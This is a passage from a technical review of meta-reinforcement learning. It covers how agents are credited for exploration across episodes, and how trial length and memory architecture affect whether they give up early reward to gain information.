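$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At λ = 1, the sum equals the actual return minus the forecast, which is unbiased for the chosen discount but noisy. At λ = 0, only the first surprise remains. For values in between, surprises that come much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps later get almost no weight.

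The eleven-armed bandit shows what can go wrong. Take a two-pull trial without discounting, and a network that normally searches the ordinary arms, so that *V* starts at 3.2. This time the network pulls the informative arm, gets 0.55 on average, and knows how to use the payout, so it will earn 5 on the last pull. If the value function has learned this too, the first pull's surprise is 0.55 + 5 − 3.2 = 2.35. But suppose the value function still predicts 1.4, the average for an uninformed guess. The first surprise is then −1.25, the second is 5 − 1.4 = 3.6, and the credit for the informative pull is

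$$-1.25+3.6\,\lambda$$

For any λ below about 0.35 this is negative, so training discourages the pull even though it raised the total reward. The error lasts until the value function becomes accurate enough, which takes more informative pulls.

Duan and colleagues set λ to 0.3 for bandits and for the ten-state problems. Surprises more than a step or two ahead then hardly count, so credit from one 10-step episode to the next has to pass almost entirely through the value function. In the maze they used 0.99, which extends the range to about 50 steps. Schulman and colleagues, who worked on simulated robots without trials, usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. They explain that lowering λ tends to be safer than lowering γ, because a λ below 1 biases the updates only if the value function is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 underweights delayed effects even if the value function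 is accurate.

To predict rewards that come after a reset, the value function needs the history of the trial as input. If it received only the agent's position, it would give the same forecast whether or not the agent had found the shortcut. Duan and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network for the value function, and in the maze the policy and the value function shared one recurrent network. The calculation also has to continue across the reset. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets the forecast to zero when an episode ends, and doing so within a trial would prevent actions from getting any credit for rewards in later episodes.

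One result suggests that the outer loop limited RL² more than the network did. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the RL² agent earned 438.9 points and the Gittins method earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's score, so the architecture could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. It is unclear whether the discount, the low λ or something else held the agent back, because the imitation experiment removed all of them together.

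### Crediting exploration with later reward only

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from MAML. They argued that its updates did not account for how the experience collected before the weight adjustment affects the reward after it. Their variant, E-MAML, adds the missing credit:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(\tau_m)\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau_m)}_{\text{MAML}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau_m)}_{\text{added by E-MAML}}\Big]$$

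In this formula, τ̄ is an attempt before the adjustment, τ is one after it, θ′ stands for the adjusted weights and *M* is the number of samples. The added term makes an early attempt more probable when high reward follows the adjustment, and it does not depend on the reward of the early attempt itself. Stadie and colleagues expected this to free the agent to explore, which is what the E in the name refers to. They acknowledged that the validity of this interpretation "remains an open question".

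*ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) agreed with E-MAML that exploration before the adjustment needs credit, and traced the lack of it to an error in the original MAML code that dropped the relevant term from the gradient. But it argued that E-MAML assigns this credit badly, because it treats the weight adjustment as an unknown part of the environment and credits early actions directly in proportion to later reward, which is noisy. The exact MAML gradient uses the known form of the adjustment, and gives more credit to early experience whose learning step points in the same direction as the step that would raise later reward. Unbiased estimates of that gradient are also noisy, so *ProMP* proposed an estimate that has some bias but less noise. *MAME* (2019) repeats the diagnosis that MAML learns to adapt quickly from useful experience without learning to gather it.

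E-RL² carries the idea over to recurrent agents. Stadie and colleagues call it a less principled extension, and it requires only a small change to RL². They divide the episodes of a trial into exploration episodes and exploitation episodes. The network receives its rewards as input in both, so it can still learn from them which squares are valuable. When training computes the return, it sets the rewards of exploration episodes to zero:

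$$G_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'}r_{t'}\,\chi_{t'},\qquad \chi_{t'}=\begin{cases}0&\text{in an exploration episode}\\1&\text{in an exploitation episode}\end{cases}$$

Apart from the discounting, this is the objective with *K* free episodes. An action in an exploration episode can receive credit only through its effect on the exploitation episodes. The environment resets between episodes, so that effect has to pass through the hidden state.

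### Krazy World and the mazes

Stadie and colleagues built Krazy World to test both methods. It is a grid whose rules the agent has to work out again in each task. Goal squares give 1 point each without ending the episode, and a grid can contain several. Death squares end the episode. There are also walls, ice, teleporters, locks that need a key, and energy squares that keep the agent from running out of energy and stopping. The squares' colours and the effects of the movement commands can change between tasks. The agent sees only the three-by-three area around itself. For comparison, a standard algorithm (Q-learning) that trained for 5 million steps on each test grid averaged 1.2 points, and human players averaged 2.7.

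On each of 64 test grids, RL² and E-RL² played three exploration episodes and were then scored on the fourth and fifth. MAML and E-MAML made one weight adjustment before being scored. E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million training steps. E-RL² overtook it at around 14 million and finished with the highest score, although its early results varied the most. MAML eventually matched E-MAML but took much longer. Plain RL² did poorly, and its results varied widely between runs.

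Stadie and colleagues looked through the RL² agent's episodes and found it "consistently finding a single goal square and then refusing to explore any further". RL² also reached fewer goals than the other agents, which agrees with this. E-MAML was the most consistent at visiting every type of square, which fits the idea that its extra term encourages exploration.

Reward during exploration is a plausible explanation. A goal square the agent has already found gives a guaranteed point, while an unknown square may end the episode. An agent that dies while exploring loses whatever it could still have earned in that episode under plain RL², but only the chance to learn more under E-RL². But the comparison favours E-RL², because the scores cover only the kind of episode that E-RL² trains for. Stadie and colleagues do not compare total reward over all five episodes, so E-RL² may have given up more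 in the first three than it gained in the last two. It is also possible that exploring would have raised the trial return and that RL² failed to learn to explore.

The second test used mazes of 20 by 20 squares, with a penalty for hitting walls. The two recurrent methods beat the two based on MAML. Stadie and colleagues think this is probably because remembering the layout matters more in a maze. E-RL² solved many of the mazes, RL² and E-MAML solved them only sporadically, and MAML usually learned only to avoid the walls. Both recurrent agents were slow to discover the wall penalty. Zeroing the exploration rewards cannot fully explain this, since plain RL² counted the penalty in every episode and was also slow.

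## Trial length and memory carried between episodes

When the objective includes reward from later episodes, an early loss is worth accepting only if enough episodes follow to make up for it. Longer trials therefore make information more valuable, but they also make training harder and require the agent to remember what it learned for longer.

### When a trial is long enough to justify learning

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out when learning is worthwhile in a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other, risky arm gives rewards that vary around an average μ with standard deviation σₗ. This average is fixed within a trial but drawn anew for each trial from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, so the risky arm is worse in most trials but better in some.

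The agent has *T* pulls, which Lange and Sprekeler call its lifetime. It pulls the risky arm *n* times, estimates its average payout, and then stays with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total}\mid n]=-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu_n>0\mid\mu)\big]$$

where μ̂ₙ is the estimate after *n* pulls. Each exploratory pull loses 1 point on average compared with the safe arm, so exploring here is a clear case of early sacrifice. On each of the remaining *T* − *n* pulls, the agent earns μ on average if its estimate is above zero, and nothing otherwise. An agent that never explores earns 0, so exploring is worthwhile if some choice of *n* makes the total positive.

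Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the agent explores once. Its estimate lies halfway between the prior mean of −1 and the payout it saw, so it switches to the risky arm only if that payout was above 1. This happens in about 8% of trials, and the risky arm then earns about 0.32 points per pull. Averaged over all trials, the exploratory pull adds 0.025 points to each later pull. It takes 40 later pulls to make up for the 1 point lost, so exploring first becomes worthwhile at a lifetime of 41 pulls. The other thresholds below come from the same formula.

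| Spread between tasks (σₚ) | Noise in payouts (σₗ) | Exploratory pulls | Shortest lifetime at which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 368 |

A wider spread between tasks lowers the threshold, because the risky arm is more often much better than the safe one. Noise raises the threshold, because the agent needs more payouts to learn the same amount. When σₗ is 3 instead of 1, it needs nine times as many payouts and loses nine times as much reward getting them.

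The lifetime at which learning becomes worthwhile therefore varies between settings. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary that depends on the ratio of noise to spread, and a longer lifetime makes learning worthwhile in more settings. Their formula fixes the number of exploratory pulls in advance. If an agent could instead stop after a low reward or continue after a high one, learning would become worthwhile at a somewhat shorter lifetime.

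They then trained RL² agents on many combinations of spread and noise. To measure exploration, they tested the agents on bandits where the risky arm was always worse and counted how often each agent pulled that arm. The counts largely followed the theory. Where learning was not worthwhile, training produced agents that always chose the safe arm, even in trials where the risky one was better.

Near the boundary, where exploring was only slightly better than not exploring, the result depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks there from different starting weights. Some learned to explore, while others never pulled the risky arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. So a trial just long enough to make exploration optimal may still be too short for training to teach it reliably.

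A second experiment used a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every task, the medium one was in one of five places, and the largest was in one of 11 places along the far edges. Reaching any reward sent the agent back to the start, so one lifetime could contain many short runs. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained with the longest searched for the large one.

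When too few steps remained to reach a distant reward again, these agents switched to the small one nearby. A fixed habit of exploring would not produce that switch, but a rule tied to the clock in the network's input could. The agents also earned less reward per step the more the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime. They may have learned rules that work only at the training length, or they may have planned sensibly from a wrong estimate of the time left.

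### RL² on short and long trials

Duan and colleagues varied trial length on bandits and on randomly generated ten-state problems. The table compares RL² with the Gittins method on 50-armed bandits, and with the best hand-designed algorithm at each trial length on the ten-state problems.

| Problem | Trial length | RL² | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-armed bandit | 10 pulls | 6.8 | 6.5 | +4.6% |
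| 50-armed bandit | 100 pulls | 84.9 | 85.2 | −0.4% |
| 50-armed bandit | 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 | −5.3% |
| Ten-state problems | 10 episodes | 156.2 | 150.2 | +4.0% |
| Ten-state problems | 25 episodes | 445.7 | 427.8 | +4.2% |
| Ten-state problems | 50 episodes | 936.1 | 930.7 | +0.6% |
| Ten-state problems | 75 episodes | 1,428.8 | 1,449.2 | −1.4% |
| Ten-state problems | 100 episodes | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 | −3.0% |

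RL² does best on short trials. With ten pulls and 50 arms, an agent cannot try every arm once, so it has to settle for a reasonably good one early. The Gittins method is optimal for a discounted problem with no end, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. RL² can therefore beat their version over ten pulls without beating the true optimum.

The ten-state problems have 50 average rewards and 450 free transition probabilities to learn, but ten episodes last only 100 steps. Duan and colleagues think that RL² did well here because it learned to stop exploring and start exploiting sooner than the other algorithms.

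As trials get longer, there is more time to benefit from careful exploration, and RL² falls behind. On the bandits, the experiment in imitating the Gittins method suggested that the cause was the outer loop rather than the architecture. Besides the discounting problem, longer trials mean each update draws on fewer separate tasks. Duan and colleagues used batches of 250,000 for both kinds of problem. If that number counts steps, as it usually does with this algorithm, a batch holds 25,000 bandit trials of ten pulls but only 500 trials of 500 pulls.

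The number of arms matters too. With five arms and 500 pulls, RL² was only about 1% behind the Gittins method, so a long trial need not be much of a problem if there is little to explore.

In the maze experiment, Duan and colleagues trained the agent on two attempts per maze and then tested it on five. Successful attempts took an average of 52.4 steps on the first try, then 39.1, 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 on the next four. The agent kept most of its improvement after the second attempt, but its later attempts were around 10% longer. An agent that reliably remembered the target's position should have done at least as well on the third attempt as on the second. Even on the second, the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

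The drop from 52.4 to 39.1 steps is good evidence that the agent carries information across the reset, but weak evidence that it gives up early reward for later reward, since finding the target quickly earns more reward on the first attempt too. Giving up early reward would mean taking detours that lengthen the first attempt and shorten later ones, and average step counts cannot distinguish those detours from ordinary searching.

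### What different memories lose

If the agent gives up reward in the first episode to get information it needs in the tenth, its memory has to keep that information through the episodes in between.

An RL² agent's recurrent hidden state has a fixed size, so storing new observations leaves less room for earlier ones. Resetting part of the state between episodes frees space but discards information, and Duan and colleagues found no benefit when they tried it. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that recurrent agents are very sensitive to how much history the hidden state captures, and that the right amount depends heavily on the task.

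Precise recall seems to be the main weakness. In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) compared agents on nine tasks that depend on remembering specific facts. An existing agent with a GRU memory averaged 0.19 out of a possible 1, and their transformer agent averaged 0.999. The two agents also differed in training method.

A transformer can keep a record of every step and use a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant ones at each decision, so it doesn't have to compress the history in advance. But storage grows with the length of the trial, and the total computation for attention grows with the square of that length. If limited memory forces the agent to keep only recent steps, it loses the first episodes entirely.

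An agent that keeps every record may still use them poorly. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, trained a transformer version of RL² on the same family of ten-state problems. When trials ran past about 500 steps, it began to earn a smaller share of the reward available to an agent that knew the task. Their alternative runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the trial and gives the transformer that algorithm's running estimates of what each action is worth and counts of how often the agent has tried each one. This version kept improving as trials got longer. The estimates take up the same space regardless of trial length, but this implementation needs to observe the state directly and works only for a modest number of states.

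**Learned task beliefs.** VariBAD and similar methods compress the history into an estimate of which task the agent faces. If the estimate is accurate, the agent needs little else from the history. But Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, point out that the policy cannot easily go back to a specific past observation that becomes important later. Suppose an agent saw a side passage in the first episode, but its belief recorded only the target's likely position. If the passage later matters, the agent has to look again. Bhatia and colleagues add that an accurate belief may be hard to learn if the tasks vary widely, and impossible if the test task lies outside the training range.

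Najar and colleagues' method uses one memory within an episode and stores a summary when the episode ends. In later episodes, the agent uses attention to retrieve relevant information from these summaries. At the end of the tenth 200-step episode, a transformer with the full history would search about 2,000 records, while this agent would search summaries of the nine earlier episodes.

They also describe a cheaper version that keeps only a running average:

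$$c_e=\alpha\,c_{e-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar h_e$$

where *h̄*ₑ is the summary of episode *e*. With α at 0.5, the first episode makes up only 0.2% of the average after ten episodes. That would suit an agent whose latest experience is the most informative, but it is a poor way to keep something learned through an early sacrifice. The default version avoids this fading, although it can still lose whatever a summary leaves out. (Language-model agents can carry written reflections between episodes instead.)

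### The same agents after eight times the training length

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested several of these memories under the same training method. In their Key-to-Door task, an agent searches a dark eight-by-eight room for a hidden key and then a door, and repeats this in the same room until time runs out. The researchers trained every agent on 500-step trials, then froze its weights and ran it for 4,000 steps.

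Recurrent Summary Memory keeps an exact record of up to 32 recent steps in a buffer. When the buffer fills, the network writes a new summary from the old summary and the buffer, then clears the buffer. Another design, Memo, adds a new summary each time and keeps all the old ones.

| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors reached, first 500 steps | Doors reached, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
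| Recurrent state (GRU) | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 |
| Transformer, full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Transformer, window of 40 steps per layer | 246 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| Memo, accumulating summaries | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 |
| Recurrent Summary Memory | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 |

The first 500 steps include the search for the key and door, so an agent that remembers where they are should reach more doors later, as the GRU and Recurrent Summary Memory did. The full-history transformer barely improved on its first score, even though its memory still contained every step. Memo's score fell sharply, but a version with summaries at fixed intervals reached 31.4 doors at the end.

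On 500-step trials, most of these memories performed too similarly to tell apart reliably, so short tests can hide large differences in how well a memory lasts. But the comparison measures how agents perform on trials longer than any they trained on, so it does not show that a transformer trained on 4,000-step trials would fail.

Old records in memory explain only part of the decline. On a separate maze task, clearing the memory at every new attempt prevented Memo's performance from declining, but not the full-history transformer's. The transformer may also have declined partly because its input reached sequence positions that were absent from training.

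Wang, Xue and colleagues also tested whether their agent used its summary. When they replaced it partway through a trial with the summary from a different room, the agent's behaviour shifted towards that room's layout. Clearing the summary at every rewrite removed its benefit. These results are stronger evidence of memory carryover than rising scores alone, because the interventions changed only the memory. They still don't show that the agent gave up early reward for later reward, for the same reason as in the maze.

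A good memory also discards what no longer applies. When the room changed every 500 steps without a memory reset, Recurrent Summary Memory averaged 9.4 doors per new room, while the other memories in the table averaged fewer than two. Recurrent Summary Memory still recovered in only about a third of the rooms.

### How far trials now reach

Limited memory and low discount factors kept early meta-RL agents to short trials. Grigsby and colleagues report that unstable training had restricted nearly all methods to discount factors of 0.99 or less, which limited planning to about 100 steps ahead. *AMAGO* raised the usual value to at least 0.999. A reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight at 0.99 and about 61% at 0.999.

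To make this stable, *AMAGO* trains on many discount factors at once. Early in training, the network may learn little from distant rewards, but some of the shorter horizons usually provide a useful signal. *AMAGO* also replays stored experience instead of discarding it after each update, and normally gives the transformer a context as long as the whole trial.

On Key-to-Door, this agent adapted within 500 steps. An agent trained with Algorithm Distillation to imitate the recorded progress of another learning algorithm took several thousand steps longer. Grigsby and colleagues explain that the imitating agent can adapt only as fast as the examples in its dataset, while their own agent learns to maximise return over whatever trial length the designers choose.

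The longest test in *AMAGO* was a corridor in which the agent sees a cue at the first step and needs it at the last. *AMAGO* solved it at lengths of up to 10,000 steps, where the graphics processor ran out of memory. *ReLIC* (2024) reports in-context reinforcement learning over 64,000 steps, including on visual tasks. These figures count steps, so they cannot be compared directly with the number of episodes over which giving up early reward could increase the total. The corridor also shows the agent the cue without requiring it to give up any reward, so it tests whether the agent can remember information for 10,000 steps, but not whether it would sacrifice reward to get that information.

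Longer memory can also hurt performance. On a set of robot-arm tasks, Grigsby and colleagues found that agents with longer contexts did about as well in training as those with shorter ones but slightly worse on new tasks, perhaps because they overfitted to a small range of training tasks. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), another survey, cautions that long context is "not automatically better". It recommends that researchers report the context window, the reset rules and whether memory persists across episodes. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether an agent could carry what it learned from early exploration into the next episode.

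## Whether exploration requires credit across episodes

In the experiments so far, training credited early actions with reward from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether agents need that credit to explore. They expected exploration to depend on three conditions: a task that repeats, a memory that spans episodes, and credit for later reward. They varied each condition separately, and on one of their two tasks the agents kept exploring without credit for later reward.

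### Three conditions, varied one at a time

Their agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model with about three billion weights. They trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It read a stream of actions, observations and rewards and predicted the value of each possible next action.

The training algorithm was Deep Q-Network (DQN), which moves the predicted value *Q* of an action towards a target. If an episode is a single pull of a bandit arm, the target is

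$$y=r+\beta\max_{a'}Q(h',a')$$

where *r* is the reward from the pull, *h*′ is the history after it, and β is the cross-episode discount, which they normally set to 0.9. On the last pull of a trial, the target is just *r*.

All the training data came from random actions. The agent therefore saw the results of every kind of action, including ones it would have avoided, and did not have to explore during training. Wang and colleagues' network had no such data, which is probably why it needed a bonus for varied actions.

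The first task was a three-armed bandit in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise gives 0. The second was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal in *t* steps earns 1/*t*. After every episode, the trial ended with probability 1/*n*, so trials lasted *n* episodes on average. The scores below are scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and one that knows the task gets 1. The ε-greedy rule usually picks the arm that looks best and otherwise picks one at random.

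| Average episodes per trial | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, ε-greedy | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.050 |

Shrinking the context window, with trials averaging 30 episodes, had a similar effect.

| Context window (tokens) | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
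|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

Frozen Lake needs the longer context because its episodes take up more tokens. On the bandit, the agent with a 256-token context did at least as well as the one with a 1,024-token context.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration needs both repetition and memory. They define exploration as choosing actions to acquire information, but they measure it mainly by total reward, which can fall for reasons other than a lack of exploration. In a trial of one pull, even a perfect learner scores 0 because it can't use what it learns. An agent that forgets everything also gains nothing from exploring. The tables therefore show when exploration raises reward, but give only indirect evidence of when agents explore.

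The three conditions also overlap, because shortening the trials removed credit for later reward. The target drops the second term when a trial ends, so the value of the next episode counts on average for 0.9 × (1 − 1/*n*) of its full weight, where *n* is the average number of episodes per trial. This fraction is 0.87 for trials averaging 30 episodes, 0.6 for three and 0 for one.

### Removing the credit

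Rentschler and Roberts set the cross-episode discount to zero, so that an action in one episode got no credit for reward in the next. They had predicted that exploration would disappear. On the bandit, they reported no appreciable loss of performance but gave no score for this condition. On Frozen Lake, the score was 0.408, compared with 0.670 when the discount was above zero.

The Frozen Lake difference is larger than the reported uncertainty (±0.089 and ±0.074). But the averages cover 100 test runs, so that uncertainty probably reflects variation between runs, not between separately trained agents. Rentschler and Roberts also report that the credited agent closed 55.2% of the gap between random and perfect play in what seem to be the same settings, without explaining how this fits with 0.670. Credit probably helped on Frozen Lake, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the agent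 trained without it still scored about 60% as much as the credited agent.

The agent trained with credit across episodes also did not always explore well. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it reached a goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, much like the RL² agent in Krazy World. In the worst runs, it kept walking into walls.

Rentschler and Roberts tested the bandit agent trained without credit across episodes by repeating the same bandit many times, each time first filling the agent's context with different random experience. Its first choices varied widely between runs, and later ones became more uniform. They suggest that the network was doing something close to Thompson sampling, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A value network normally predicts an average reward, but if the details of a long context shift its predictions in a seemingly random way,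 each prediction might act like a draw from the range of plausible rewards. Taking the action with the highest draw would then resemble Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that this mechanism is "not theoretically established".

If this explanation is right, credit across episodes mattered more on Frozen Lake because the network had to represent the spread of rewards over many steps, which is harder than representing it for a single pull.

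### A simpler explanation

With β at zero, the bandit target is just the reward from the current pull. A network that fits this target perfectly predicts each arm's average reward given the history, and the agent greedily picks the arm with the highest prediction. This rule involves no sampling, but the agent's choices can still look like exploration.

Suppose that each arm's payout probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so every arm starts with an expected reward of one-half. If the first pull fails, the estimate for that arm falls to one-third, and the greedy agent tries another. If the pull succeeds, the estimate rises to two-thirds, and the agent stays. By calculation, in at least two-thirds of very long trials, the agent eventually finds an arm whose estimate never falls below one-half and stays with it. Such an arm pays out 81% of the time on average, compared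 with 50% for an arm picked at random. The agent has changed arms and improved without ever accepting a lower expected reward to gain information.

The greedy rule can settle permanently on a bad arm. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) illustrates this with two arms that pay out 90% and 10% of the time. The agent tries each arm once and then follows the observed averages. There is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that the good arm fails on its first pull and the bad arm succeeds, in which case the agent never returns to the good one. Over a long enough trial, the agent loses a lot of reward when this happens. But Jedor and colleagues show that greedy choice often beats UCB when there are many arms and relatively few pulls, because it quickly settles on a good arm while UCB is still testing the rest.

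Transformers can also do well this way. In *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning*, Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer only to predict rewards from a task's history. When it chose the arm with the highest predicted reward, it had lower regret (reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm) than transformers trained to imitate a bandit algorithm or to name the best arm. The arms in these tasks were related, so each payout gave information about arms the agent had not tried. The method failed when the researchers weakened those relations by adding new arms. They also warn that the greedy rule may explore too little, and offer a version that chooses partly at random.

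Greedy choice could also explain the varied first pulls in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. When all arms have the same expected reward, tiny errors in the agent's predictions decide which one it picks, and different random contexts would produce different errors. As evidence accumulates, the predictions for the arms differ by more, and the errors no longer decide the choice.

The two explanations predict different choices after particular histories. Suppose the first pull of a three-armed bandit pays out. If every payout probability was equally likely beforehand, Thompson sampling switches to another arm half the time, while a greedy agent always stays. Choices after such histories could therefore distinguish the two rules, which variation averaged over whole runs cannot do.

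A similar score doesn't show that an agent uses Thompson sampling, either. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two properties that any agent acting on samples from correct Bayesian beliefs must have. In a simple bandit, the agent's choice probabilities should depend only on how often it has pulled each arm and how much reward each arm has given, not on the order of the pulls. And if the agent simulates future pulls using its own predictions, its choice probabilities after those pulls should, on average, equal its current ones.

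They trained three types of transformer on recorded bandit data. All three violated the first property, and the two that could be tested for the second violated it in nearly every setting. One of them still earned about as much as Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed rewards. Making the network ignore the order of past pulls did not remove the other violations. These transformers learned by predicting recorded or optimal choices rather than by DQN, so the result does not refute Rentschler and Roberts's explanation. Even small deviations can be statistically significant with 5,000 samples per test.

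If an agent behaves variedly in early episodes and improves in later ones, that is therefore weak evidence that it gives up early reward for later reward. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* uses the diversity of a language model's attempts as a measure of exploration, and the same caution applies to that measure.

### An informative action that is never best

A better test offers the agent an action that reveals useful information but would not earn the most reward under any hypothesis about the task. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) gives an example. One of *K* actions earns 1 and the others earn 0. A further action earns 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action, so trying it once reveals the winner. Thompson sampling chooses only actions that might be best, so it never chooses this one, which earns at most 1/2. *A Tutorial on Thompson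 Sampling* (2017) repeats the example and notes that an optimal algorithm would choose the revealing action for its information.

The eleven-armed bandit has the same structure. A greedy agent avoids its informative arm, and the pseudo-Thompson agent should avoid it too, because even a lucky draw for that arm could at best tie with an unlucky draw for an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues added this bandit to test whether an agent would accept a short-term loss, because on their earlier bandits with related arms, an agent could do well while always choosing the arm it believed would give the most reward.

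Their network regularly chose the informative arm first, which is much better evidence of credit for later reward than any result from Rentschler and Roberts's bandits. Kuo and colleagues' RL² agent also passed this test even though it did not use the information reliably, so passing shows only that an agent accepts the loss, not that it benefits from doing so.

Retraining Wang and colleagues' network with a discount factor below about 0.22, the threshold for five pulls, would be a useful control. The network should stop choosing the informative arm if credit for later reward explains that behaviour. If it didn't stop, something else in the training would have to be responsible.

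### Imitation and rewards for information

An agent could also choose the informative arm because it learned to imitate another agent that does. Imitating experts who already know the target would not teach this, but a network trained on the choices of Wang and colleagues' agent could learn to pull the informative arm without receiving any reward. This is a particular concern with pretrained language models, because human-written text contains many examples of giving something up to learn something. To check for this, researchers would need to test the same model before reinforcement learning and again after training without credit for later reward.

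The other alternative is to reward the agent for the information itself. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), an agent has to identify a hidden target and can first consult tools, which differ in reliability and in how much they reduce the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer earns nothing. Wu and colleagues trained transformers with different rewards, then compared them with several decision rules on histories where those rules prescribe different actions. They chose the histories before looking at the trained agents' behaviour.

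Agents trained on the final result acted most like the optimal planner. Another group received a reward after each tool call for immediate progress towards an answer, with no credit for later progress. These agents still paid for information, but they acted most like the knowledge gradient, a rule that here bases an observation's value on how much it would improve the very next decision. They had learned to pay for information because the reward covered it directly.

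Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit a call received for later progress. At a credit discount of 0.5, agents agreed more with the knowledge gradient than with the optimal planner, but at 0.7 they agreed more with the planner. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the actions favoured by the training reward became optimal on every test history, and further increases made little difference. Credit for later reward clearly mattered on histories where the rules chose different actions. Rentschler and Roberts's bandits contained no action that only a planner would choose, which may be why removing the credit did not appear to hurt performance.

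Transformers trained to imitate the optimal planner, using its action scores directly, also learned to act much like it. The differences between training methods also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained language model, and persisted when Wu and colleagues reworded the task. But these tasks consist of a single episode with no resets, and the agent is told how reliable each tool is. The results therefore concern credit between steps and do not directly replicate the experiment on credit between episodes.

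Varying the number of remaining pulls can help separate these explanations. Information-directed sampling, the method the 2014 paper proposes, chooses actions with a low ratio of squared expected loss to information gained about the best action. At the start of the eleven-armed bandit, this ratio is about 8.6 for the informative arm and 40 for an ordinary one (calculated using natural logarithms). The rule does not depend on how many pulls remain, so it would choose the informative arm even on the last pull. By contrast, the 2014 paper's version of the knowledge gradient multiplies the value of information by the number of pulls remaining.

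| Decision rule | First choice with five pulls left | First choice with one pull left |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected immediate reward | ordinary arm | ordinary arm |
| Thompson sampling | ordinary arm | ordinary arm |
| Information-directed sampling | informative arm | informative arm |
| Knowledge gradient, weighted by time left | informative arm | ordinary arm |
| Highest total reward | informative arm | ordinary arm |

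This comparison is fair only if the agent has trained on trials of both lengths and can see how many pulls remain. Otherwise, an agent that learned from later reward might choose the informative arm on the last pull because it learned to do so when more pulls remained.

Telling the last two rules apart requires a task where one observation is not enough to change the agent's choice. In another example from the 2014 paper, one arm pays out half the time. The other pays out either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and the agent gives the higher rate at most a one-in-four chance. One success could not make the uncertain arm look better than the known one, so an agent using the knowledge gradient never tries it, however long the trial. An agent that plans several pulls ahead would try it if enough pulls remained.

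Another check is whether an agent seeks information it can't use. The same paper describes a shop that can display any selection of its products, and a customer who picks a favourite from those on display. Displaying everything is always best, but an algorithm with a fixed bonus for learning about the customer may hide the favourites to find out which product the customer likes next best. Hiding the top product halves the reward, and the shop never needs to know the customer's second choice. An agent trained only on total reward has no reason to hide the top product.

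## Why agents trained on trial reward often refuse the early loss

Training on trial return gives an agent a reason to sacrifice early reward for later reward, but an untrained agent will struggle to learn to do so. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes how training can remove exploration before the agent has learned to benefit from it.

### How training removes exploration

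This failure occurs only when two conditions hold. First, the agent can earn the highest trial return only by taking exploratory actions that give up immediate reward. Second, those actions raise the trial return only if the agent is then reliable enough at using what it found.

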